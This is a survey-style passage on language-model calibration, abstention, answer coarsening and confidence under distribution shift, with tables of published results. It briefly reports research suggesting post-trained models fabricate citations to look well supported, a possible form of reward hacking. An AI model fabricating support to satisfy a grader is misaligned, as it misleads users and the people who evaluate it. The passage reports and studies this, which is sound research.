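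Evidence that rewards cause confident errors is harder to find. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in pretrained ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Part of that difference remained when Naboulsi compared the request for citations with a request for an equally long answer.

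These results fit the idea that post-training rewards answers that look well supported. A simple grader that saw only surface features, such as the number of citations, preferred the post-trained models' output 86% of the time. But Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. The models may instead have learned to follow the instruction to cite something. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training and measure the effect. The experiment with stated penalties did not do this, because it changed only the instructions.

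A stated penalty also makes a test less like ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a model how sure it must be before answering.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can build the cost of overconfidence into training with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a model that states its true chance of being right. The Brier score is one example. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence s, the expected penalty is

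p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²,

which is smallest when s equals p. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, stating 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24, while stating 1 has a penalty of 0.40.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such rules in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the scores its outputs receive. The method gives the model a risk tolerance as an input, so one model can learn to abstain at many thresholds. It also extends calibration from whole answers to individual claims, which would let a model flag one doubtful date in a long reply.

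Yona and colleagues point out that the correct expression of uncertainty depends on what the model currently knows. A fixed training example that answers "I don't know" teaches the model to express false doubt if it has already learned the fact. Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because it scores the current model's answers, so it can adjust as the model's knowledge changes.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a task without regard to its confidence, can also change its confidence signals. Flores and colleagues fine-tuned six models on translation, question answering and mathematics, and compared 12 confidence scores before and after. They describe their results as calibration, but they measured ranking, using the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. Ranking got worse in 112 of the 216 cases and better in the other 104.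 About 40% of these changes were statistically significant.

The nearly even split may partly reflect how the study counted gains and losses. Higher confidence means higher token probability but lower token entropy, and the two published scores often changed by almost equal and opposite amounts, such as +0.209 and −0.208 for one model's translations. If Flores and colleagues did not reverse the entropy scores before counting, they would have counted the same improvement once as a gain and once as a loss.

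The starting point also matters, because a model that has not yet learned a task may not produce meaningful answers to score. When Flores and colleagues compared the first and last passes through the training data, ranking got worse in 110 cases, but only two of the changes were significant. A confidence threshold is still worth testing again after fine-tuning, because the prediction-rejection ratio fell by as much as 0.29 between consecutive passes, and the score that worked best for a task could change during training.

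### Whether models know the limits of their knowledge

Yona and colleagues argue that language models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and have improved less at recognizing which facts they lack. They suspect models may never separate all their right answers from their wrong ones. As evidence, they cite the AUROC range above and a comparison of leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. In that comparison, models that rarely made errors declined many questions, and no model combined high accuracy with few errors. They also cite work in which models learned through training to admit deliberate rule violations but not factual mistakes.

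Park and colleagues are more optimistic. They asked models factual questions from a collection called TriviaQA and, separately, whether they knew each answer. Their measure, d′, compares how often a model answers "yes" when it is right with how often it does so when it is wrong:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when right) − Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when wrong),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A value of 0 means no discrimination, and about 1 is moderate. The two "yes" columns below follow from the published rates.

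| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 51% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

Gemini 3 Flash correctly predicted whether it could answer a question correctly 91% of the time, the best result among the three proprietary models. But it got 93% of the questions right, so always predicting "yes" would have been slightly more accurate.

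To train the small Qwen model, Park and colleagues made many copies with slightly different weights, scored each copy, and moved the weights towards those of the better ones. A copy received two points for a right answer with a "yes", none for a wrong answer with a "yes", and one for any answer with a "no". If the reward had depended only on whether the "yes" or "no" matched the answer's correctness, a model could have received full marks by always giving a wrong answer with a "no".

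The improvement extended beyond the training questions. Park and colleagues taught a smaller Qwen model facts about fictional events and then trained its self-evaluation only on TriviaQA. The model's d′ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Familiar names cannot explain this result, because the events were not in the model's original training data.

The measurements from the two groups are compatible. After training, Park and colleagues' three Qwen models all had an AUROC of about 0.75, within the range that Yona and colleagues consider too low to remove errors without also losing many correct answers. A d′ of 0.95 corresponds to about the same AUROC if the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Park and colleagues therefore show that training can bring weak models up to the level of much larger ones, but not that it can take any model far beyond that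 level. Yona and colleagues do not prove that a limit exists.

Yona and colleagues propose a less demanding goal called faithful uncertainty. A model should sound confident when it would give the same answer again and unsure when it would probably give a conflicting one. Its wording has to match its own probabilities, so a mistake it repeats consistently still counts as faithful. If the answers in a group are 60% likely to be right, the model can give them with a suitable hedge instead of withholding them all. But a hedge does not show which part of an answer is in doubt. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* gives the example of "probably March 10, 1879", which leaves the reader unsure whether to distrust the day, the month or the year.

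## How language models give less specific answers

When a language model answers "1879" instead of "probably March 10, 1879", the reader can tell which part of the date the model can support. Language models have no fixed hierarchy of categories, so developers need another way to find a coarser answer that the model's knowledge supports. For short questions, researchers first derived the coarser answer from repeated samples and later trained models to give it directly. For long texts, they edit individual claims.

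### Stating what the samples have in common

In December 2023, Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". Bils was born on December 1, 1958, so every full date was wrong but every year was right. Their method, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), recovers the year in two steps:

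1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling.
2. Give all the answers to a language model and ask for the most specific answer consistent with every one of them, or "IDK" if they have nothing meaningful in common.

They tested DRAG with two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model of the time, on GRANOLA-EQ, the 12,452 questions with ordered answer lists described earlier. An answer counted as correct if it matched any item on the question's list. Accepting coarser answers raised measured accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points with DRAG, but by only about five with ordinary decoding, because the models then nearly always gave specific answers.

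The medium-sized PaLM 2 got 50% of the questions wrong with ordinary decoding. DRAG and the methods that told the model to say "IDK" when unsure all reduced this to between 35% and 37%. But the "IDK" instructions made the model abstain on as many as 20% of questions, compared with 7% for DRAG. About 20% of DRAG's answers were right at a coarser level, up from 5%.

The benefit was largest for obscure people and places. As subjects became less well known, accuracy on the most specific answers fell steeply, while accuracy counting correct answers at any level of detail flattened out. Yona and colleagues conclude that models often have coarse knowledge of rare subjects. They also caution that coarse answers are easier to guess. For example, a model could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name.

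DRAG's second step is sensitive to outliers. If 19 samples give 1879 and one gives 1912, no single year, decade or century fits all 20, so a model that follows the instruction strictly would have to give a very broad range or abstain. Later methods require only most of the samples to agree.

### Vaguer claims from nested sets of answers

Samples often disagree in ways that no standard category covers. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, handled this by building a set of answers and then writing a claim to fit it:

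1. Sample 100 answers and group those that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer and add the others in order of similarity, so that each set contains the one before.
3. For each set, ask a language model to write a claim that fits the answers inside the set and rules out those outside it.
4. Use Learn-Then-Test, the conformal method described earlier, to choose how many of the 100 samples a set must cover.

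The method prioritizes similarity over frequency because similar answers are easier to describe together. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if more samples gave 2016. The instructions in step 3 present the answers as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes. Without this framing, the writing model often left out false answers, so its claim didn't match the set.

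The main test used Llama 3 8B to answer SimpleQA questions and GPT-4o to write the vaguer claims. Accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range, but the guarantees were weak. The permitted error rates ran from 55% to 95%, so even the strictest guaranteed only 45% accuracy. Jiang and colleagues report higher accuracy than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2% on SimpleQA. But they changed the grading so that it did not penalize less specific answers, so the comparison is between vague answers and specific ones.

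The less specific claims can also be hard to check. For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, the method replaced "Kiev" with "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", and people disagree about which cities qualify. Simply telling Llama to be less specific worked worse, because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" regardless of the confidence level requested.

Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on about 3,800 of these rewrites so that it could make a claim vaguer without sampling. The trained versions followed the requested confidence level more closely than the original model, even on biographies, which were not in the training data. The rewriting can still fail. At a moderate confidence level, "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" became "born in the year 1994", but at a higher level it became a statement that his birthday was not a typical or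 common one. The original date does not imply this vague statement, so it is a new claim rather than a coarser one.

### Training a model to choose its level of detail

*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, by Lukas Ellinger and Georg Groh, uses repeated samples only during training. Afterwards, the model gives a single answer at a suitable level of detail. The training data come from questions about when and where well-known people were born and died:

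1. Ask the model each question 20 times.
2. Find the most specific value that at least 16 of the answers share, such as a year or a country.
3. Rewrite the model's own answers so that they state this value. If no value reaches 16, use "I don't know" instead.
4. Fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.

The training data therefore differ between models. The data for LFM2.5-1.2B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, included 89 full dates and 748 examples of "I don't know", while the data for Gemma 4 31B included 1,318 full dates and 105 such examples.

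A small second source carries 5% of the training weight and covers other kinds of questions, such as who founded a company. The model compares each accepted answer with 20 wrong ones of the same kind. The training example uses the most specific answer that the model rates above all 20, as long as the model also passes this test at every coarser level.

A control experiment on LFM supports the idea that the improvement comes from the agreed values. When Ellinger and Groh trained the model on single answers it had given, rewritten at their original level of detail, its score on dates fell slightly, from −0.74 to −0.76. Training it instead on the agreed values for the same questions raised the score to 0.04. These scores use the utility described earlier, in which a wrong answer scores −1.

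### A test of whether coarsening is selective

A model can raise its utility by making every answer vaguer, without distinguishing doubtful answers from reliable ones. Ellinger and Groh therefore compared each fine-tuned model with a baseline made from the model's answers before fine-tuning, all coarsened to one fixed level, such as the year. They chose the level that gave the highest utility on the test questions themselves, which favours the baseline.

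Suppose a model always gives full dates, and they are right for half the people and right only in the year for the rest. Full dates average 0, because the right and wrong ones cancel out. Years average 0.54. Choosing between the two at random averages 0.27, while giving full dates only where they are right averages 0.77. More generally, if the choice of level has nothing to do with which answers are right, the expected utility is

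Σ q_l × u_l,

where q_l is the share of answers given at level l and u_l is the average utility of always answering at that level. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. Beating the best fixed level with the same underlying answers therefore requires choosing levels according to which answers are likely to be right.

| Model | Questions | Untrained | Best fixed level | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned minus fixed (95% interval) |
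|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | dates | −0.74 | 0.03 (century) | 0.03 | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| | places | −0.34 | −0.08 (country) | 0.10 | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.27) |
| Ministral 3 3B | dates | −0.24 | 0.15 (year) | 0.30 | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.22) |
| | places | −0.12 | −0.04 (country) | 0.05 | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.19) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | dates | 0.20 | 0.29 (year) | 0.38 | 0.08 (−0.003 to 0.16) |
| | places | −0.19 | −0.08 (country) | 0.12 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) |
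| Gemma 4 31B | dates | −0.03 | 0.30 (year) | 0.16 | −0.14 (−0.24 to −0.05) |
| | places | 0.19 | 0.19 (city) | 0.17 | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.10) |

The three smaller models scored above the best fixed level on both kinds of question, although LFM's lead on dates was only 0.001. Three of these six differences were clearly above zero. Gemma scored below the best fixed level on both kinds of question, and clearly below it on dates.

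Fine-tuning also changed how often the models answered, whereas the fixed-level alternative kept the untrained model's abstentions. The shares below are calculated from the published accuracy and the utility with and without the error penalty. Each cell gives the figure before and after training.

| Model | Questions | Right at some level | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | dates | 14% → 56% | 86% → 14% | 1% → 30% |
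| | places | 31% → 48% | 65% → 8% | 4% → 44% |
| Ministral 3 3B | dates | 38% → 70% | 61% → 10% | 0% → 20% |
| | places | 44% → 32% | 56% → 6% | 0% → 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | dates | 61% → 70% | 39% → 20% | 0% → 10% |
| | places | 40% → 65% | 59% → 18% | 0% → 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B | dates | 50% → 63% | 48% → 36% | 2% → 2% |
| | places | 59% → 61% | 40% → 39% | 1% → 0% |

Ministral improved on places largely by abstaining, leaving 62% of those questions unanswered. Abstaining on the right questions is also a form of selectivity, but it differs from choosing a suitable level of detail, and Ellinger and Groh note that their comparison does not separate the two. A fairer test of coarsening alone would let the fixed-level alternative abstain on the same share of questions.

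Gemma's problem seems to have come from its training data. On the questions set aside for development, the date values that at least 16 of Gemma's 20 samples agreed on had an average utility of only 0.26, so even a model that reproduced them perfectly would probably have scored below the fixed level's 0.30. Requiring all 20 samples to agree would have raised the average to 0.36 while still covering 86% of the questions. Ellinger and Groh used the same threshold for every model and did not retrain Gemma with a stricter one.

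Other methods sometimes did better than fine-tuning. DRAG, with 20 samples per question, scored higher on places for Ministral (0.17 against 0.05) and Qwen (0.18 against 0.12), though Qwen's difference was within the margin of error. LFM sometimes repeated the instructions instead of combining its samples. A prompt that asked for a broader answer when details were uncertain raised Gemma's score on places from 0.19 to 0.33, the best result for that model. The same prompt changed Qwen's scores by only 0.02 and lowered Ministral's score on places.

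### Coarser answers to unfamiliar kinds of questions

Ellinger and Groh also tested the fine-tuned models on SimpleQA, on TruthfulQA (817 questions about common misconceptions) and on 2,654 GRANOLA-EQ questions of kinds not in the training data. To see whether fine-tuning made answers coarser mainly where the original model had been unsure, they compared the least confident quarter of answers with the most confident quarter. They measured confidence by average token log-probability.

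In every combination of model and dataset, low-confidence answers were more likely than high-confidence ones to become coarser. When the language model GPT-6 Luna judged which of two answers was more specific, the odds ratio ranged from 1.31 for LFM on SimpleQA to 11.26 for Qwen on GRANOLA-EQ. If 10% of high-confidence answers became coarser, a ratio of 1.31 would mean that about 13% of low-confidence answers did, and a ratio of 11.26 would mean about 56%.

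Low-confidence answers might already differ in length or detail. After Ellinger and Groh adjusted for these differences, every odds ratio was still above 1, and 20 of the 24 confidence intervals excluded 1. The other four intervals were all for TruthfulQA, where Gemma's odds ratio fell from 2.62 to 1.21 when GPT-6 Luna judged the answers.

These ratios show when answers became coarser, but not whether they improved. To measure improvement on the GRANOLA-EQ questions, Ellinger and Groh used the rule described earlier, which ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one. When two answers were both right, they preferred the more specific one.

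| Model | Right | Wrong | Fine-tuned answer preferred | Untrained answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 7% → 38% | 93% → 48% | 46% | 4% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 12% → 36% | 88% → 58% | 32% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20% → 53% | 79% → 44% | 39% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25% → 36% | 24% → 61% | 14% | 47% |

Gemma declined about half of these questions before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that the original model won, the fine-tuned model had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. Fine-tuning taught the smaller models to abstain, but it seems to have taught Gemma to answer, perhaps because the training data contained so few examples of "I don't know".

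The same rule explains the earlier result that generic replies such as "an author" won more comparisons than they lost. After training, each model gave a correct, more specific answer to 32–34% of questions, up from 7–25%. The generic replies still won 48% of comparisons against Qwen and more than 60% against each of the others. This result reflects the rule as much as the models, because a generic reply is always right and so beats every wrong answer and every abstention, even though it gives the reader no information.

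Some of the correct coarser answers also require little knowledge. When asked who wrote the *Henriade*, LFM first answered "Jean Racine" and, after training, "a French author". The author was Voltaire, so the new answer is right, but someone could guess it from the title.

### Deleting doubtful claims from long text

Deleting the doubtful claims from a biography with 50 claims leaves the rest, but deleting the only fact in an answer is the same as abstaining. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, turned deletion into a method with a stated error rate. They split a GPT-4 answer into separate claims, scored each one and deleted those below a threshold set by a conformal calculation on labelled examples.

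The guarantee applies to the whole answer, so with a 90% target, at least 90% of edited answers should contain no wrong claims. The share of fully correct answers rose from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for short factual questions and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while most of the claims remained.

Mohri and Hashimoto point out that deleting claims also makes an answer less specific, because a text with fewer claims is true in more possible cases. But deleting a whole claim can discard parts of it that the model knows. If only the day in "born on 14 March 1879" is doubtful, deleting the claim also removes the year.

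### Replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones

Selective Abstraction, which Goren and colleagues introduced in 2026, tries to keep that knowledge. It has four stages, and the same language model carries out all of them:

1. **Generation.** The model writes an answer.
2. **Atomization.** It splits the answer into claims that each state one fact about one subject.
3. **Abstraction.** It scores its confidence in each claim. For a claim below the threshold, it writes a sequence of vaguer versions, such as "born in March 1920", "born in 1920" and "born in the 1920s", and scores those too. The system picks the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies.
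4. **Reconstruction.** The model combines the selected claims into a readable text.

Goren and colleagues measure how specific a claim is by counting how many entities it could describe. Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The formula used for hierarchical coverage gives "born in London" a score of 0.39 and "born in England" a score of 0.28. Coverage is the share of this information that remains after editing, and risk is the share of claims that are wrong.

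Goren and colleagues tested five language models on two sets of questions: FactScore, which asks for biographies, and LongFact, which covers many subjects. Compared with deletion, Selective Abstraction reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 20.7% on FactScore and 13.2% on LongFact. The reductions for individual models ranged from 9.9% to 35.6%. In a test of one model, both methods did worse with token probabilities than with stated confidence, but Selective Abstraction's advantage over deletion barely changed, from 26.3% to 26.8%.

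Asking the model to rewrite each doubtful claim once, without producing a sequence of versions, did nearly as well. Selective Abstraction reduced the area by only 7.1% on FactScore and 8.3% on LongFact compared with this simpler method, and was slightly worse for one model on FactScore. Most of the benefit seems to come from allowing vaguer claims at all. Editing claims individually also appears to matter, because telling the model to match its detail to its uncertainty while writing gave a risk about 12 percentage points higher on FactScore and 10 points higher on LongFact at the same coverage.

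The extra stages take time. In a small test with gpt-oss-120b, the average time per answer rose from 109 to 281 seconds.

### How much coarsening adds to deletion

A second comparison, by Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), found a much smaller advantage. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* proposes compositional selective specificity, in which the system either keeps each claim, replaces it with one coarser version or omits it. The system scores how well the available evidence supports each version and applies separate thresholds to original and coarser claims. Calibration on held-out examples selects the pair of thresholds with the highest utility among those that keep unsupported claims below 10%.

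A supported claim scores 1 in its original form and 0.6 in its coarser form. An omitted claim scores 0, and an unsupported claim scores -1. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact questions. The number of coarser claims is calculated from the published totals.

| Method | Claims in the text | Of these, coarser | Supported | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 0 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
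| Abstaining on whole answers | 7,365 | 0 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Coarsening, thresholds not calibrated | 10,948 | about 2,110 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Deletion | 10,823 | 0 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Coarsening, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | about 260 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
| Coarsening with perfect knowledge of support | 11,056 | about 250 | 100% | 0.936 |

Deletion alone achieves about five sixths of the improvement from 0.846 to 0.913. The calibrated system kept almost as many original claims as deletion did and added about 260 coarser ones, of which roughly 17 were unsupported. With uncalibrated thresholds, the system made about 2,110 claims coarser, including many that had enough support to keep unchanged, and its utility fell below that of deletion.

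Even knowing exactly which claims had support would not have helped much more, because only about 250 of GPT-5.4's roughly 900 unsupported original claims had a supported coarser version. Deletion was the best option for the rest. Having more than one coarser version of each claim might have made it possible to keep some of these, since a claim that gives the wrong year may still give the right decade.

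This may partly explain why Selective Abstraction improved more on deletion, since its models generated about four vaguer versions of each claim on average. The two studies also measured different things. Goren and colleagues averaged over a wide range of thresholds, including strict ones that delete a lot of text, while Huang and colleagues compared systems at one setting, where deletion removed less than 8% of the claims. The accuracy of the original text alone does not explain the difference, because Selective Abstraction's largest gain on FactScore was for GPT-5.2, the model with the lowest risk.

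The value of 0.6 for a coarser claim is also a choice. With the counts above, coarsening would still beat deletion if a supported coarser claim were worth only 0.1, but only slightly. Huang and colleagues also ran smaller tests on other questions and with a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Calibration helped each time, but none of these tests included deletion, so their case for coarsening over deletion depends on the LongFact run.

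### Model judges and rewriting errors

Both comparisons rely on automatic measurements. Goren and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, one of the five models they tested, to check claims against Wikipedia. On 500 claims that they also checked by hand, 92% of those the model marked as supported were right, and it marked 91% of the right ones as supported. The information measure is less exact. On 100 claims, its scores differed from a person's estimates by 0.11 on average, about the difference between "born in London" and "born in England". Such errors matter less in an average over thousands of claims, unless they systematically favour vague or specific ones. Huang and colleagues do not report comparing their support labels with human judgements.

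Even people find it hard to judge how specific an answer is. Ellinger and Groh asked two annotators which answer was more specific in each of 200 pairs of short answers. The annotators agreed on 68% of the pairs before discussing their differences. GPT-6 Luna matched their final decisions on 73.5%.

Rewriting a claim to make it vaguer can introduce errors that deleting it avoids. Goren and colleagues inspected 582 rewrites, each meant to make a claim vaguer, and found that 96.2% were valid. Most of the invalid ones changed a different part of the claim, and seven did not follow from the previous version. Model judges rated 95.6% of the selected claims as fully preserved in the final text, 2.1% as omitted and 0.2% as distorted.

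That last check was for selected claims that had disappeared or changed, so it could miss new ones. In an example about the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak, the first text attributed transmission to contact with infected animal blood or tissue in laboratories. The version at a 98% threshold described contact with infected bodily fluids and added that the virus spreads directly between people, a claim the first text did not contain in that form.

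An edited text can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. In another example, the original text gave two amounts raised by the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign. These were $115 million in eight weeks and a further $2.8 million in the 2010s. After editing at a 90% threshold, only the $2.8 million remained, which a reader could mistake for the total. Deletion has the same weakness, because it can also remove one claim and keep another that depends on it. Goren and colleagues checked ten biographies for claims that had lost necessary context and found only four among 619, but this check would not necessarily catch a misleading total.

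At strict thresholds, the remaining claims can contain almost no information. A biography of the film director George Cukor had a risk of 70% before editing. At a 75% threshold, the risk fell to 38% and the text kept 68% of the information. At 98%, the risk fell to 17%, but the text kept only 18% of the information and ended with the claim that Cukor was "an older adult" at the end of his life. Huang and colleagues warn that developers could use vagueness to make a weak system look trustworthy. They recommend reporting both the share of claims that are supported and how much supported detail remains.

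### Whether readers prefer the vaguer text

Goren and colleagues compared 100 answers edited by Selective Abstraction with the unedited originals. Three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol judged which version would be more useful to the person who had asked, with no indication of which one had been edited. The majority judgment favored the edited version in 58 cases and the original in 21, with 21 ties.

The result depended heavily on which model wrote the answer. The edited version won 18 times and never lost for gpt-oss-120b, but won three times and lost 12 for GPT-5.2. In many of those losses, the judges found the two versions about equally correct, so the edited one was less detailed without being clearly more accurate. Yet GPT-5.2 also had the largest improvement over deletion on FactScore, so a better tradeoff between risk and coverage does not guarantee a more useful text at a particular threshold.

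Only one person judged any of the pairs, rating 30 of the 100 and agreeing with the majority of the model judges on 25. The test also compared text with vaguer claims only with unedited text. Neither Goren and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues asked readers to choose between a text with vaguer claims and one with the same claims deleted, at the same error rate. Yaniv and Foster's experiments suggest that readers' choices may not match the scores, since most participants preferred a narrow estimate that was slightly wrong to a very wide one that was right.

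## Confidence when the data differ from the training data

A fitted temperature or a conformal threshold is reliable only for inputs that resemble the examples used to set it. A wildlife classifier may be used on images taken by new cameras, in different light or of new animals. Researchers call such differences distribution shift. Ideally, confidence would fall with accuracy, and the system would give coarser answers without anyone changing the threshold.

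### Kinds of shift and the answers they allow

*Know When to Abstain* (2025) separates covariate shift, where the inputs change but the possible classes don't, from semantic shift, which typically introduces classes absent from the training data. These two categories are too broad for fallback, because the best answer depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Example | Is there a correct coarser answer? | What a sound fallback does |
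|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs are corrupted | Fog blurs the photograph | Yes, at every level | Gives coarser answers as detail disappears |
| The setting is new, the classes are the same | Another hospital's scanner | Yes, at every level | Keeps detail only where accuracy has held up |
| Class frequencies change | Huskies far outnumber malamutes at a new site | Yes, at every level | Corrects the probabilities, then chooses a level |
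| A new class has relatives in the hierarchy | A dog breed missing from the training data | Yes, but only above the leaves | Answers "dog" |
| A new class has no relatives | A teapot shown to a tumour classifier | No | Abstains |

When only the class frequencies change, a developer who knows the new ones can multiply each class's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescale the results to sum to 1. For example, if a classifier trained on equal numbers of huskies and malamutes gives each breed a probability of 0.5, the corrected probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 at a site where nine in ten dogs are huskies and the rest are malamutes. Without the correction, the system would answer "dog" when it could have answered "husky". The correction works only if each breed looks the same at the new site as in the training data.

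If a tumour classifier is shown a teapot, even the root of its hierarchy, "tumour", is wrong. A system that might receive such inputs needs a way to abstain that is separate from answering with the root.

Most research on unseen classes only tests whether an input belongs to a known class. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) instead assigns the input to the most suitable broader category in a class hierarchy. *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) does this by combining networks trained at several depths of the hierarchy. *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (2022) trains one network to choose among the children of each category, and multiplies the probabilities along the path to get the probability of each most specific class. For a dog of an unfamiliar breed, this network might give "dog" a probability of 0.98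 and each of three known breeds about 0.33, so the system could answer "dog". But the network might also classify the new breed as a familiar one with high confidence.

### Calibration on distorted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on 80 altered versions of each test set, made with 16 types of distortion at five strengths. The methods included an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten networks. The table gives the quartiles of expected calibration error (ECE) across the altered test sets.

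| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

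Accuracy and calibration worsened with stronger distortion for every method. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, lost much of its benefit. On ImageNet it reduced the lower quartile of expected calibration error (ECE) by 46% but the upper quartile by only 21%. On a dataset of advertisement clicks, where the researchers simulated shift by replacing category values at random, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

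The ensemble's advantage was largest where calibration was worst. Its size does not seem to explain this advantage, because doubling the number of filters in a single CIFAR-10 network did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or strong distortion. Abe and colleagues later found that a wider network could match an ensemble when the two were equally accurate, but widening the networks in the 2019 test did not make them more accurate on distorted images.

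The ranking of the methods varied with the dataset and how much the data had changed. On handwritten digits, a variational network was the least accurate on the ordinary test set but had the best Brier score on digits that were substantially rotated or moved. Variational networks were hard to get working on larger problems. On the advertisement data, dropout overtook the ensemble in Brier score when more than 60% of the category values were random.

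Classes missing from the training data were harder still. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unseen classes. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right. With a fallback threshold of 0.9, the model would have given all of these predictions at full detail.

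### Realistic changes and pretrained models

Tests with artificial blur and noise may not predict how a model will behave when a hospital buys a new scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore tested their 420 models on changes that occur in practice, such as new mammography scanners, different stains on tissue samples and camera traps in new places. They also ran a harder test that switched from photographs to sketches and paintings. They compared models trained from scratch with classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models, including CLIP.

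For single models, the most effective remedy was to add pictures of textures to the calibration images, about one for every ten, and label each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. The researchers then fitted the temperature as usual. This improved calibration on changed data, even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. It also worked for the fine-tuned classifiers, giving the lowest average ECE across familiar and changed data on six of the eight tasks.

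The textures probably help by raising the temperature, which lowers confidence on every input. This is appropriate when the model's accuracy has dropped, but it can make the model underconfident on familiar images. Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration on changed data often came with worse calibration on familiar data. A fallback system adjusted this way would give less detailed predictions in ordinary use but make fewer errors after a shift.

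Label smoothing and entropy regularization are training methods that discourage extreme confidence. Before any later adjustment, combining them gave the best calibration on changed data, as measured by ECE, on seven of eight tasks for models trained from scratch and on six for fine-tuned models. After temperature scaling or a similar adjustment, no training method consistently did better than the standard one.

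Ensembles of three models were better calibrated on changed data than their members, with every calibration method tested. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging worked best on changed data, while fitting a single temperature after averaging often worked better on familiar data. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence. Ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results overall.

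De Jong and colleagues, by contrast, found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights hardly disagreed. The difference may come from how the ensembles were built. Roschewitz and colleagues drew three models for each ensemble at random from models with different designs or pretraining, so their results are weaker evidence for ensembles made by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times.

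### How Bayesian averaging can do harm

Even if ensembles help because they approximate Bayesian averaging, a closer approximation can do worse when the data differ from the training data. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found this in many tests in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approximates the posterior closely but takes a lot of computation. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian neural network was more than five percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one. On the most heavily pixelated images, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the conventional network.

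Their explanation starts with pixels that never vary in training. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corners are always black:

1. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weight attached to it has no effect on any training prediction.
2. The training data therefore contain no information about that weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior.
3. Each network drawn from the posterior has a random value for the weight.
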